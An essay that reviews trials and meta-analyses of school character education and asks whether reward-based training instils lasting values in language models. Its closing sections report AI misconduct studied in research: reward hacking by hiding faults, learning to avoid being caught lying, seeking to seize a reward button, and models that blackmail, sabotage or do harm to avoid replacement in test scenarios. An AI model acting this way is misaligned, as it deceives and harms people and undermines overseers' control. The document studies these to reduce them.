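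A trial in Zurich suggests that schools can influence how a child develops in less obvious ways. Manuel Eisner, Denis Ribeaud and colleagues randomly assigned 56 primary schools to receive a program called PATHS, a parenting course, both or neither. PATHS, one of the seven programs in the 2010 federal trial, teaches emotional and social skills, with routines such as exchanging compliments. Prizes are not central to it.

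More than a decade later, Giuseppe Sorrenti and colleagues found that children who had received PATHS were more likely to finish academic high school and go to university. They had become less impulsive and disruptive and earned higher grades, but did no better on standardized tests. Teachers may have given better grades to children who were easier to teach. Swiss schools sort pupils into academic and vocational tracks early, so a slightly better grade can get a child into the track that leads to university.

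The moral results were less impressive. When Margit Averdijk and colleagues studied the same children at 13 and 15, they found few effects on delinquency, drug use or antisocial behavior. A program can evidently affect how people's lives turn out without much changing how they treat others.

The benefits of better classroom management may not last after pupils leave the class. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of the Incredible Years® Teacher Classroom Management programme* describes a trial in which 40 schools trained teachers to manage behavior and 40 did not. After nine months, pupils in the program schools had slightly fewer emotional and behavioral difficulties, averaging 5.5 points against 6.2 in the other schools. The difference had disappeared by 18 months, when most of the children presumably had a new teacher, and it did not return.

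None of this rules out a real change in values. Owen's new friends might teach him to be kind, or he might discover that he likes being trusted. A better path could then lead him to care, which fits Allport's account of motives that become independent of their origins. But Owen could have no criminal record at 20 whether or not his values changed, so researchers need more direct measures to tell.

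### Programs that relied on relationships instead of prizes

The Child Development Project, which began in San Ramon, California, in the 1980s, tried to foster concern for others without rewarding it. Its developers discouraged teachers from controlling pupils with prizes and punishments. According to ASCD, children in three elementary schools worked in cooperative groups, helped other people, and discussed stories and classroom incidents to practice seeing things from another person's point of view. Teachers pointed out considerate behavior and used discipline to prompt moral reasoning.

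After five years, pupils in the project showed more consideration for other people's needs in interviews than pupils in the comparison schools did, and they preferred kinder ways of settling conflicts. Over the five years combined, observers also saw more friendly and spontaneously helpful behavior in the project's classrooms, though not at every grade level. They did not see less bad behavior.

Those results are encouraging for people who think schools can do without rewards, but they came from pupils who were still in the program. Victor Battistich and colleagues (2004) later followed pupils from an expanded version into middle school. They reported that former program pupils were more committed to school and misbehaved less, especially if their elementary schools had carried out the program well. The schools that carried it out well may have had other strengths. Neither study included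 a group that received the same lessons with rewards added, so neither can show whether avoiding rewards made a difference.

The most direct evidence of a lasting change in children's concern for others comes from a mentoring trial in Germany. Fabian Kosse and colleagues (2020) studied second graders and randomly offered some of the poorer children a mentor, usually a university student, who met the child about once a week for a year. The two might cook, visit a zoo or talk. Mentoring took place outside school, and mentors did not give points for kindness.

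Kosse and colleagues measured altruism by letting children divide valuable tokens between themselves and another child. They also measured trust and asked mothers how helpful their children were in everyday life. Mentored children scored higher on a combined measure of all three, and still did about two years after the mentoring ended. The gap between poorer and richer children largely closed. The researchers think the mentors provided some of the attention and example that other children get from their parents.

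Mentors may well have praised children who shared, but the program made no reward depend on kindness, and the children's generosity still lasted. Rewards are therefore not necessary for lasting concern. The evaluation did not test whether rewards would have prevented it, because no group of children received both a mentor and a reward card.

Johannes Abeler, Armin Falk and Fabian Kosse then tested the children's honesty about four years after the mentoring ended. The children could gain by lying, and their reports were as private as in Bucciol and Piovesan's coin toss. Those who had been given a mentor were more honest than those who had not, even though they no longer had mentors whose approval might matter.

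## What the pooled studies show and why they look better than the large trials

Trials of character education often disagree, so researchers have also pooled them in meta-analyses. They express each study's result as an effect size and average these, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The averages are clearly above zero, which is puzzling because the two federal trials and the English trial of the Good Behavior Game found little or no benefit for the average pupil.

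*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Character Education Programs* (Brown, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) pooled 214 studies with 307,512 participants. It included studies up to 2017 that compared a character education program with a control condition and reported enough data to calculate at least one effect size. The average effect size was 0.24 (95 percent confidence interval 0.19 to 0.28).

A program with this effect would move an average pupil from about 50th place to about 41st among 100 comparison pupils ranked from best score to worst. If one program pupil and one comparison pupil were picked at random, the program pupil would have the better score about 57 times in 100, compared with 50 if the program did nothing.

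Marvin Berkowitz and Melinda Bier, who worked on that meta-analysis, had earlier collected research up to 2004 for the review *What Works in Character Education*. A later reanalysis of 64 studies from that collection found an average effect of 0.33 (interval 0.21 to 0.45). *A Meta-Analysis on the Relationship Between Character Education and Student Achievement*, which covers 52 studies, links character education to better schoolwork and to more compassion, integrity and self-discipline. It reports somewhat larger effects in high school than in elementary school.

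Social and emotional learning programs also have positive average effects. *The impact of trial stage, developer involvement and international transferability* (Wigelsworth, Lendrum and colleagues) pooled 89 studies published between 1995 and 2013. Each study had a control group and tested a program for all pupils during school hours. The average effect was 0.33 on helpful behavior and 0.28 on conduct problems. Another meta-analysis, summarized by EdCentral, found smaller effects of 0.14 on behavior and 0.15 overall.

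Some of the newest work focuses on conduct. The Youth Endowment Fund's *Social and Emotional Learning Universal Toolkit Technical Report* (2026) links programs for all pupils to a 24.5 percent reduction in violence across 22 studies, nearly all of them cluster-randomized trials. In a school where 20 pupils in 100 would otherwise be violent, a reduction of that size would leave about 15. *Social and Emotional Learning Programs and Students' Prosocial Behavior* (2026), a meta-analysis in the *Review of Educational Research*, defines prosocial behavior as voluntary behavior intended to benefit others. This is closer to virtue than most outcomes in the field because it includes a motive. However, a teacher who rates how often a pupil helps can only guess at the pupil's intention.

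### Small studies and missing failures

Small studies strongly influence some of these averages. *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Randomized Evaluations* (Beelmann and Lösel, 2020) pooled 130 comparisons from randomized trials of social skills training for children and adolescents. It included only trials that measured antisocial behavior and excluded programs that also trained parents or teachers. Half of the comparisons involved 50 children or fewer, and the largest involved 6,733.

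Beelmann and Lösel calculated the average in two ways. The fixed-effect average was 0.11. It assumes that every program has the same true effect, so large trials dominate it. The random-effects average was 0.25. It assumes that true effects differ from program to program, which gives small studies more influence.

The choice matters. Suppose a study of 50 pupils finds an effect of 0.5 and a study of 5,000 finds 0.05. Counting every pupil equally gives an average of about 0.05, while counting the two studies equally gives about 0.28. A random-effects average falls in between. Beelmann and Lösel preferred it because the results they pooled varied too much to reflect a single true effect. That is a good reason, but a random-effects average is also inflated more if small studies overestimate the effect.

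Pooled studies will exaggerate a program's effect if researchers or journals don't publish the studies that find no benefit. Suppose a program has a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and many teams each test it on 50 pupils, half of them in a comparison group. Only about one team in 20 would find a statistically significant benefit, and those teams would report an average effect of about 0.7. If only their papers appeared, a meta-analyst would estimate the effect at about seven times its true size.

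Actual selection seems to be much milder. Brown and colleagues found signs of it, and correcting for it lowered their average, but the average stayed positive and significant. Beelmann and Lösel used trim-and-fill, which estimates how many small studies with unfavorable results are missing and adds them back. It added two, and the average fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. Studies in journals and books averaged 0.27 and dissertations 0.15, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Trim-and-fill is unreliable when true effects vary as much as these do, so the correction may be too small. Even so, these results give little reason to think that unpublished failures explain the whole gap.

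*Effective Features and Practices that Support Character Development* (Berkowitz, Bier and McCauley, 2016) explains that *What Works in Character Education* aimed to find out what is effective and identified 33 effective programs. Studies gathered for that purpose may also overrepresent programs that worked, which could be one reason their average of 0.33 is higher than the 0.24 that Brown and colleagues found.

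### Designs, measures and developers

Weak study designs don't fully explain why the pooled studies look better than the large trials. The meta-analysis that EdCentral summarizes did find smaller effects in randomized trials, but Beelmann and Lösel's average of 0.25 comes entirely from randomized trials, so weak designs can't be the main reason for it. What Works Clearinghouse's *Character Education* (2007) covers 93 studies of 41 programs, of which only 18 studies of 13 programs met its standards. Eleven of those 18 measured behavior. By the clearinghouse's calculations, three of the six randomized trials among the 11 found a significant improvement, as did two of the five studies without random assignment. The studies without random assignment were therefore no more likely to find an improvement, though 11 studies are too few to be conclusive.

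The table shows how average effects differed with other features of the studies.

| Studies compared | Average effects | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers ran the program / teachers or other practitioners ran it | 0.32 / 0.22 | Beelmann and Lösel |
| Schools had extra support / ordinary conditions (helpful behavior) | 0.37 / 0.18 | Wigelsworth and colleagues |
| Schools had extra support / ordinary conditions (conduct problems) | 0.34 / 0.15 | Wigelsworth and colleagues |
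| Developer led the study / independent study (helpful behavior) | 0.25 / 0.29 | Wigelsworth and colleagues |
| Developer led the study / independent study (conduct problems) | 0.20 / 0.37 | Wigelsworth and colleagues |
| Observers recorded behavior / someone filled in a rating scale | 0.51 / 0.18 | Beelmann and Lösel |
| Study appeared by 2000 / later | 0.33 / 0.13 | Beelmann and Lösel |
| Children already had behavior problems / program was for everyone | 0.49 / 0.11 | Beelmann and Lösel |

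Effects on helpful behavior and conduct problems were about half as large when schools had only their usual staff and resources as when they had extra support. Schools had extra support in more than two-thirds of the 89 studies, so the overall averages exaggerate what an ordinary school can expect.

More surprisingly, Wigelsworth and colleagues found no consistent advantage for programs when their developers took part. The criminologist Manuel Eisner, who worked on the Zurich trial of PATHS, named the two usual explanations for such an advantage. The high-fidelity view is that developers run their programs better, and the cynical view is that their hopes influence the study. Wigelsworth and colleagues also found no sign that schools ran programs with fewer problems when developers took part.

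This does not rule out developer bias. The coders judged a developer's role from author lists, methods descriptions and declarations of interest, so they could have counted a study by a developer's spouse as independent if the paper did not mention the connection. Wigelsworth and colleagues also note that developers may lead early trials, before a program is finished, which would weaken their results. An individual program can still do poorly when independent researchers test it. Kavlifondet's *Passport to Success* describes the first independent randomized trial of a program that only its developer had documented. The trial, in 62 English schools, found no significant effect on anxiety and depression.

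Ratings by pupils, parents and teachers do not seem to have inflated Beelmann and Lösel's average either, since rating scales gave smaller effects than observation or official records. A few extreme results raised the figure for observation, but it was still 0.36 without them. Some of these came from counting behavior such as talking loudly or leaving a seat, which a program can change without making a child less aggressive. Observers in the 2022 federal trial likewise counted fewer disruptions in classrooms where teachers rated the pupils no better.

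Much of the gap between the pooled studies and the federal trials disappears when we compare similar programs. The federal trials were recent and tested programs for all children. In Beelmann and Lösel's collection, programs of that kind evaluated since 2001 had an average effect of only 0.05, compared with 0.25 for older ones. The difference between old and new could be due to chance, but the 2010 federal trial could easily have failed to detect an effect of 0.05. The overall average of 0.25 is higher partly because it includes many older studies of children already in trouble.

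A school that runs such a program for all its pupils should probably expect an effect of about 0.05 to 0.2 while the program lasts. The Youth Endowment Fund's figure on violence is a reason to expect some effect.

### What remains afterward

Few researchers have checked whether the gains last. *Components Related to Long-Term Effects in the Intra- and Interpersonal Domains* (Mertens, Deković and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 15 percent of the studies in a 2011 meta-analysis of social and emotional learning collected data at least six months after the program ended. Of the studies collected by Wigelsworth and colleagues, 8 percent measured pupils after more than 18 months. *Do Early Social-Emotional Learning Programs Have Lasting Effects Through Middle School?* (Zhu, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) notes that most studies still look at effects for less than a year.

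*Promoting Positive Youth Development Through School-Based Social and Emotional Learning Interventions* (Taylor, Oberle and colleagues, 2017) reports the most encouraging follow-up results. It pooled evaluations of 82 programs that were designed for all pupils and followed up at least six months after they ended. Average effects at follow-up ranged from 0.13 to 0.33, depending on the outcome. The effect on helpful behavior rose from a non-significant 0.06 at the end of the programs to 0.13 at follow-up, on average about 20 months later. The effect on conduct problems rose from 0.07 to 0.14.

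The effects may have grown because pupils needed time to use what they had learned, but the estimates are uncertain and the effects may not have grown at all. Two of the four authors worked at CASEL, which promotes social and emotional learning, and all but one of the 82 programs came from published reports. The averages stayed significant after a trim-and-fill correction for publication bias. Pupils themselves supplied 72 percent of the follow-up measurements, which is a more serious limitation.

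Mertens and colleagues pooled 54 studies, all in secondary schools, with an average follow-up of about 28 weeks. The average effect on how pupils got on with others was 0.16, and the researchers found no sign of publication bias in these results. The effect on aggression was 0.19, but the effect on bullying was not significant. The average effect on social competence was 0.11, and it was weaker in studies that measured it later.

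Beelmann and Lösel's average effect fell from 0.25 at the end of training to 0.15 between 3 and 12 months later. After a year or more it was 0.12, but that average came from only 14 comparisons and had an interval from about −0.04 to 0.28, so the effect may have faded completely or not at all. The average effect also fell in *School-based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, a review of programs to keep pupils from being suspended or expelled. It halved to 0.15 after a year or more and was no longer significant.

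These comparisons are weakened because the early and late averages often come from different studies. Hart, Bailey and colleagues avoided this problem in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* by using 86 randomized trials that had measured the same outcomes at both times. They then examined how well the size of a program's first effect predicted its later one. *Timing Matters*, a paper on reading, cites persistence rates of this kind for cognitive skills, with 45 percent of a difference in first effects remaining after 6 to 12 months and 18 percent after one to two years. At those rates, if one program's effect was 0.20 larger than another's when the programs ended, it would be 0.09 larger after 6 to 12 months and 0.04 larger after one to two years.

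Hart and colleagues found no evidence that children keep social and emotional gains longer than cognitive ones. Social and emotional gains lasted about as well in the first year and, if anything, less well in the second. In *Using experimental variation to examine the (co-)development of cognitive and social-emotional skills*, Hart, Botvin and colleagues (2026) estimated that children in early childhood programs kept about 40 percent of their cognitive gains after one year and 30 percent after two. The estimate for social and emotional gains was about 20 percent at both times and was not distinguishable from zero.

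In *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, Hart, Bailey and colleagues also found that some programs improved adult outcomes by about 0.04 standard deviations, and that these effects were only loosely related to children's initial gains. Programs could have such effects by helping children make better friends or enter a higher school track, as may have happened in Montreal and Zurich.

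### What defenders of the programs say

Berkowitz and colleagues object to relying on randomized trials because nobody can assign a whole school's commitment at random. But researchers can limit recruitment to schools that want a program and then draw lots to decide which start first. Without the random draw, an evaluator may credit the program with improvements that a committed principal would have achieved anyway.

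The clearinghouse's strictness drew complaints too. Berkowitz told Education Week (2007) that more programs would have qualified under looser scientific criteria. The developers of Facing History, one of the programs under review, said analysts had blurred its positive results by merging findings from different areas. Merging can hide a real effect on one outcome, but it also prevents an evaluator from measuring ten outcomes and reporting only the one that improved.

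A stronger reply is that small effects matter when a program reaches everyone. Taylor and colleagues argue that the usual labels for effect sizes, under which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, are unsuitable for such programs. They cite a program that raised high school graduation by about 6 percentage points with an effect size of only 0.12. They value each extra graduation at more than $367,000 in lifetime earnings.

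The argument is sound, but it depends on the true size of the effect. Suppose the 50 worst-behaved pupils in a district of 1,000 get suspended. If behavior scores follow a bell curve, a program that improves everyone's behavior by 0.24 standard deviations would reduce the number to about 30, which is well worth having. An effect of 0.05 would reduce it to 45. That might still justify a cheap program, but probably not one that takes an hour of teaching every week.

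Defenders also say that an average can hide good programs among poor ones. Results did vary in the studies that Wigelsworth and colleagues pooled, where about 90 percent of the variation in effects on behavior was beyond what chance would explain. Brown and colleagues name three programs with above-average effects in more than one assessment: Cognitive Problem-Solving, Strong Kids and Kohlberg's moral dilemma discussions. However, evaluators of dilemma discussions have mostly measured moral reasoning, which students practice in the discussions, and a program can show above-average effects because its evaluators chose an easier outcome.

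Their last argument is that many schools run programs badly. The larger effects in schools with extra support are consistent with this. The meta-analysis summarized by EdCentral also found that programs worked better when they trained teachers' own social and emotional skills, and less well when they had little teaching time. But Beelmann and Lösel found no significant difference between short and long programs, and single-session programs did better than average in Brown and colleagues' collection, though there were few of them. Among the programs Taylor and colleagues analyzed, how well a program was run did not predict its effects at follow-up. *What we Know, and What we Need to Find out*, a review of these meta-analyses, concludes that there is "little consistency" about the conditions under which programs work best.

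Mertens and colleagues compared programs with and without each of 21 components, such as role models, group discussions and homework. Programs that taught pupils to regulate their emotions had larger lasting effects on how pupils got on with others than programs that did not (0.23 compared with 0.09). Group discussions were associated with better self-control but possibly with weaker social competence. Praise and prizes were not among the components, so the analysis cannot show whether rewarding pupils makes good conduct last longer or fade sooner.

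The clearest differences in effect depend more on the pupils than on the program. When Beelmann and Lösel considered children's age, sex and existing behavior problems together, only behavior problems predicted a larger effect. The most disruptive pupils were also the ones who benefited in the 2022 federal trial. Defenders are therefore right that averages conceal some successes, but these seem to depend more on giving a program to children who need it than on choosing a better one. Even these children may not keep their gains. In the six comparisons that followed them for a year or more, the average effect had fallen from 0.49 to 0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero.

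## Whether findings about children carry over to trained AI systems

Developers shape the conduct of language models, the AI systems that generate text, partly with rewards. If points and prizes seldom lead pupils to value honesty for itself, rewards may not lead a model to value it either. This inference holds only if rewards themselves are the reason school programs fall short, and if they work in a similar way on a model.

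### How a score changes a model

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, typically billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set them through pretraining, which teaches the model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, the model then produces outputs, a scorer grades them, and a training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scorer is often another model. *SEAL* (2024), which examines such scorers, explains that people compare pairs of responses and a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences as a numerical score.

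Suppose a model that meets a question it can't answer admits this 20 percent of the time and invents an answer the other 80 percent. The scorer gives 1 for an admission and 0 for an invention. One common method works roughly like this:

change in parameters = step size × (score − average score) × direction that makes the output likelier

The average score is 0.2, so each admission of ignorance scores 0.8 above average and becomes more likely, while each invented answer scores 0.2 below average and becomes less likely. After many rounds, the model might admit ignorance 95 percent of the time. If the scorer then started giving every output 0, each score would equal the average and the parameters would not change.

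### The argument from children

The argument has three premises:

- School premise: rewarding good conduct in schools seldom produces lasting virtue.
- Reward premise: the cause is the nature of reward, not the weakness of the programs.
- Training premise: training a model by reward shares the feature that causes the trouble.

If all three are true, developers should not expect rewarded conduct to become an intrinsic value in a model.

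Writers on AI often compare training to bringing up a child, but few cite research on rewarded children, and citations of the school trials are even harder to find. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) comes closest to citing such a trial. It quotes Alfie Kohn, the critic of rewards, who thinks children become moral only if they can work out ideas such as fairness for themselves. The quotation comes from Kohn's book on parenting, not from a school trial.

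Most of the school trials, including both federal ones, did not test for lasting virtue, so it is safer to say that nobody has shown that school rewards produce it than to say that they fail to. This lack of evidence is a reason for caution about rewarding AI models, but a much weaker one than repeated failure would be.

### Weak programs or the nature of reward

Many school programs were too small to show what reward can do. In the English trial of the Good Behavior Game, classes played for just under 18 hours in two years. That is less than 0.2 percent of the time a child is awake, assuming 14 waking hours a day, or about 10,000 hours over the two years. Outside the game, classmates could reward the opposite conduct by laughing when a pupil shouted out. The 2022 federal trial compared more reward with less, so its null result cannot show that reward itself fails.

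Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, offers another explanation for why early training fades. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, he observes that parents often succeed in shaping their children's behavior while the children live at home under close supervision. After years of living in a distant city, the children often find other behavior suits them better. On this account, people outgrow their training because they keep learning, whether or not the training used rewards.

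The laboratory experiments support the premise that rewards undermine good conduct better than the school trials do. Toddlers rewarded with cubes for helping became less helpful than toddlers who got no reward, and a weak program cannot explain that difference. But those toddlers already wanted to help, so the evidence supports the premise mainly when adults promise a prize for something a child already likes doing.

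A scorer can grade every answer in a training run, so it can reward good conduct far more consistently than any teacher could. But as with children, other influences compete with those rewards. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Model Training to Model Raising* that a model absorbs most of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, from a mixture of authors who share no set of values. Developers usually start rewarding good conduct only after pretraining, which Aydin and colleagues compare to putting lipstick on a pig. Other rewards can also encourage bad conduct. For example, a model that earns points when its software passes a test may earn more by hiding a fault than by admitting it.

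### After the scoring stops

Leo, the third-grader who earned chips for waiting his turn, keeps learning after his teacher stops giving them out. A model whose developer fixes its parameters before release does not learn from the missing rewards, so its trained behavior cannot undergo extinction, the fading of a behavior once rewards stop. This makes trained behavior much easier to maintain in such models than in children.

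Good conduct that continues after rewards stop is much less informative when a model's parameters are fixed. If Mina goes on sharing her blocks for a year without praise, she has probably found some other reason to share. If a model with fixed parameters goes on admitting ignorance for a year, that mostly shows that nobody has retrained it. Its users benefit, but withdrawing the reward doesn't test what the model values.

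A model's conduct can vary even when its parameters are fixed, because it also depends on the input. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that morally irrelevant negative material generally led models to choose less moral actions. Models' conduct therefore varies with the situation, as the conduct of Hartshorne and May's pupils did.

Marzieh Zare of Université Laval draws a stricter standard from Aristotle in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026). Zare argues that to show a model has good values, researchers need evidence that its dispositions stay stable when they disturb the model, put it in unfamiliar situations or change its incentives, as well as outputs an evaluator approves of. Zare adds that real character requires a continuous history, an integrated sense of self, and a body or something like one that gives the agent a stake in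 what happens. If Zare is right, current models lack character however developers train them, so reward is not the cause.

### Whether a model can take a reward the wrong way

The overjustification effect depends on how a child interprets the reward, which is probably why the promised certificates at the Stanford nursery school did harm and the surprise ones did not. In the training described above, the score comes after the output and need not appear in any text the model reads. Like a child who is neither promised a certificate nor shown one, the model has little chance to conclude that it was honest only for the reward.

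A prompt that mentions a reward more closely resembles a promised prize. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do various tasks. When a prompt began by promising $1,000 for success, the models rated their motivation higher, and when given two tasks to choose from, they more often picked the one with the promised money. Telling them that effort was futile had the opposite effect and also made their work worse, but encouragement did not reliably make it better.

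These models learned from human writing, so they may have been reproducing the way people talk about money. Either way, the wording of a reward can change what a model does. But Nahum and colleagues changed only the prompts. To test for overjustification, they would have had to train a model while promising it rewards, then drop the promise and see whether it did less than before.

### What a reward strengthens

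Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that the school warning applies to trained AI systems. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded act. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash at that moment, so the reward strengthens its tendencies to recognize, pick up and throw away trash. Because the button played no part in the robot's decision, the robot may come to want the trash put away without coming to want the button pressed.

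One objection is that training selects systems that get high rewards, so it should produce systems that seek reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people do not mainly aim to spread them. He also argues that a robot that cares about clearing trash would have a reason not to press a button that gives it reward, because pressing it could make the robot stop caring about trash.

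If Turner is right, reward could be how a model comes to value good conduct. But his argument does not show that the model will value the conduct its trainers intended. He notes that if a robot's goal is the only red object around, rewarding the robot for reaching the goal also rewards it for reaching red things. Similarly, a model rewarded for admitting ignorance might come to value honesty, or it might come to value only a modest tone.

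Turner limits his claim about goals mainly to one family of training methods, and in 2022 he had not analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. That gap is important because such a model's pretraining text may have included a great deal about rewards and graders. If the model reasons about the score while choosing an answer, training can strengthen that reasoning too. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports the writer gwern's objection that reward is the goal for a broad range of algorithms.

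Byrnes thinks a future AI that learned as the brain does could easily come to want the reward itself. In *Reward button alignment*, he compares a button that triggers the AI's reward to an addictive drug. An AI that saw someone press the button just before each reward would soon want more presses, and it might eventually try to seize the button. Hiding the button would make the AI less likely to want it pressed, though Byrnes still expects such an AI to seek power.

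Byrnes raises a more general problem in *Reward Function Design*, which is that an AI can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught lying. He expects an AI trained this way to learn to avoid getting caught. He writes mainly about systems that do not yet exist, but thinks the same would apply to language models if their abilities came overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning. Teachers have a version of this problem with pupils who shout out only when the teacher's back is turned.

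A model can also go wrong without being deceptive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes over-optimization, in which training relies too heavily on a score that does not match the developers' real aim. *SEAL* found that in the parts of one dataset where a second model had disagreed with the human raters, the reward model, which produces such scores, also failed to match the raters' preferences 26 percent of the time.

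These mismatches are a stronger reason for doubt about rewarded models than the overjustification effect. They show how reward can produce the wrong intrinsic value, though they don't show that reward can never produce an intrinsic value.

### What children bring with them

Toddlers help strangers before anyone has rewarded them for it, and Byrnes thinks innate drives explain much of this concern for others. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* outlines his view of the brain as two systems, one that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired one that sets the goals and rewards for that learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes two of these rewards. People feel good when they think a friend is happy and when someone they like or admire thinks well of them. He believes the second develops into pride in being honest or helpful.

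A loving home cannot supply social drives such as the desire for others' approval. Byrnes points out that people have raised wolves and chimpanzees with great affection, and that some of these animals have torn off people's limbs. The German mentoring program that made children more generous and honest may have worked because the children already cared what their mentors thought of them. A model without that concern might not become more generous or honest under a kind teacher.

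The same difference also weakens the pessimistic case. The cubes could undermine the toddlers' wish to help only because the toddlers already had one. Reward cannot undermine a wish to be honest in a model that has none, so it can only add a motive or fail to add one. Language models probably fall somewhere in between, since they learn from human writing about sympathy and shame, but it is unclear how far learning from such writing can substitute for a drive.

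Byrnes is unsure how much even human honesty depends on other people, and presents the question as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist notes that when Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught, and a powerful enough AI might have no reason to fear that. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character. In the private coin toss, some children admitted that they had lost, which gives the optimist some support.

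### Raising a model and explaining values to it

Several proposals would make training more like an upbringing. Croeser and Eckersley (2019), in *Theories of Parenting and Their Application to Artificial Intelligence*, treat careful rewards as a form of control, much like punishment, and ask developers to also consider an AI's autonomy. Mossakowski and Grass would start with strong guidance and gradually let an AI negotiate its own goals. They expect such systems to deceive less and to choose better in situations their training did not cover. They would still use reinforcement learning, but with rewards that take account of the AI's preferences. The plan assumes that an AI benefits from autonomy as a child does, which nobody has established.

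Aydin and colleagues suggest building values in from the start of pretraining by rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single "I", who learns from trusted teachers and moves from simple ideas to hard moral problems. They offer this as food for thought, report no experiment, and accept that it may not solve the problem alone. In one of their sample lessons, a grandfather says, "If you're kind to others, they'll be kind to you." This justifies kindness by what it brings in return, so even a model trained this way could learn to treat kindness as a means to an end.

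Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, object that developers cannot easily inspect values a model has picked up from stories. They would add explicit rules that a program can check. In their demonstration, protecting life ranks above telling the truth, so the program ranks lying above telling an attacker where someone is. Such a check could make conduct more reliable, but a model can pass it without valuing life or truth.

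Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies more on explanation. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 explains why the model should act in certain ways, whereas an earlier version listed separate principles. The new version keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In the 1994 experiment by Deci and colleagues, explaining the point of a dull task helped people persist with it, which gives this approach some support. But Anthropic uses the constitution in training, and a model might learn to repeat the reasons without acting on them. Hartshorne and May found a similar gap among pupils, whose moral knowledge did not predict their conduct.

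### Findings that would favor each side

Researchers can copy a model and train each copy differently, which they cannot do with a child. They could train two copies to admit ignorance, using the same questions and scores, but state in only one copy's prompts that admissions earn points. Later they would leave points out of both copies' prompts. If the copy trained with the announcement then admitted ignorance less often than the original model, while the other copy kept its improvement, the result would closely resemble the overjustification effect. It would also suggest that announcing the reward caused the harm, rather than training by reward.

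The argument from children would gain more support if both copies made up answers whenever a prompt indicated that nobody would check, or that a made-up answer would score higher. Their honesty would then depend on whether it raised their score. Turner's view would gain support if both copies stayed honest in those conditions and on tasks unlike the ones in training, such as reporting a mistake in their own work.

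Researchers could also train the copies in the opposite direction by rewarding them for inventing answers. Honesty that lasted longer under this training would be more deeply rooted, though not necessarily an intrinsic value. To learn whether reward had made the honesty shallow or deep, they would need a third copy that had become equally honest by imitating honest answers, without any scores. If all three copies became dishonest equally fast, reward would not explain how deeply rooted their honesty had been.

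## Experiments on how long trained character lasts in language models

In 2026, researchers gave language models character training and then rewarded them for cheating, to see whether the training would last. No school would run the equivalent experiment on its pupils. Other teams tested trained models in unfamiliar situations, or trained them further on unrelated work and measured how much of the character training's effect remained.

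Character training is meant to give a model stable values or traits, often based on a written document such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Developers can train a model on articles and stories about how a good AI behaves, have it imitate examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning. Only reinforcement learning resembles rewarding good conduct. Many of the experiments used the other two methods, so they test how long trained character lasts more often than whether reward can build it.

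### Transfer to new situations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its own models. In fictional scenarios, a model working on its own could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did such things in 22 percent of tests.

The researchers first had the model imitate about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations. This reduced misconduct only to 15 percent. For a second set, they instructed the AI writing the examples to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, then deleted the instruction before training. The AI resisted temptation in both sets, but in the second it was more likely to reason about its ethics. Training on the second set reduced misconduct to about 3 percent.

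In a third kind of example, a person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. For instance, the person might be able to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the AI would discuss the decision with them. The table gives the size of each training set in tokens, which are the words and parts of words that a model processes.

| Examples used in training | Millions of tokens | Misconduct in the scenarios |
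|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | 30 | 15% |
| AI resists temptation and reasons about ethics | 30 | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | 85 | About 1% |
| AI advises a person with a dilemma | 3 | About 1% |

The advice conversations also produced the best results on a broader test of misconduct. This is impressive transfer, as if a pupil who had only advised classmates about cheating then did not cheat on her own work.

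It is less clear that the reasons themselves reduced misconduct. The instruction that produced the better examples also called for openness and deference to people, so those examples differed in more than their reasoning. The advice set's results depended heavily on a last step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, misconduct was 19 percent.

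In a simpler experiment, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*) trained a small model on math solutions that put the final answer in a box. The model then boxed 10 percent of its answers to questions unrelated to math. When every training solution began with a statement that the model always boxes its answers, the figure rose to 95 percent. It rose to 63 percent when the opening sentence was instead "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which doesn't mention boxes, and the researchers cannot explain why. Some of the benefit of adding a reason may therefore have little to do with its content.

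In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that explained certain tastes in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these tastes by a concern for affordability, and the other's by loyalty to America. Both copies then trained on the same examples of these tastes, but they learned different values. The first went on to prefer cheaper art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

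The method also reduced misconduct in one test where a model handling a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm. Training on documents and then on examples reduced the rate of misconduct from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Training on examples with written-out reasoning, but no documents, reduced it to 48 and 14 percent, respectively.

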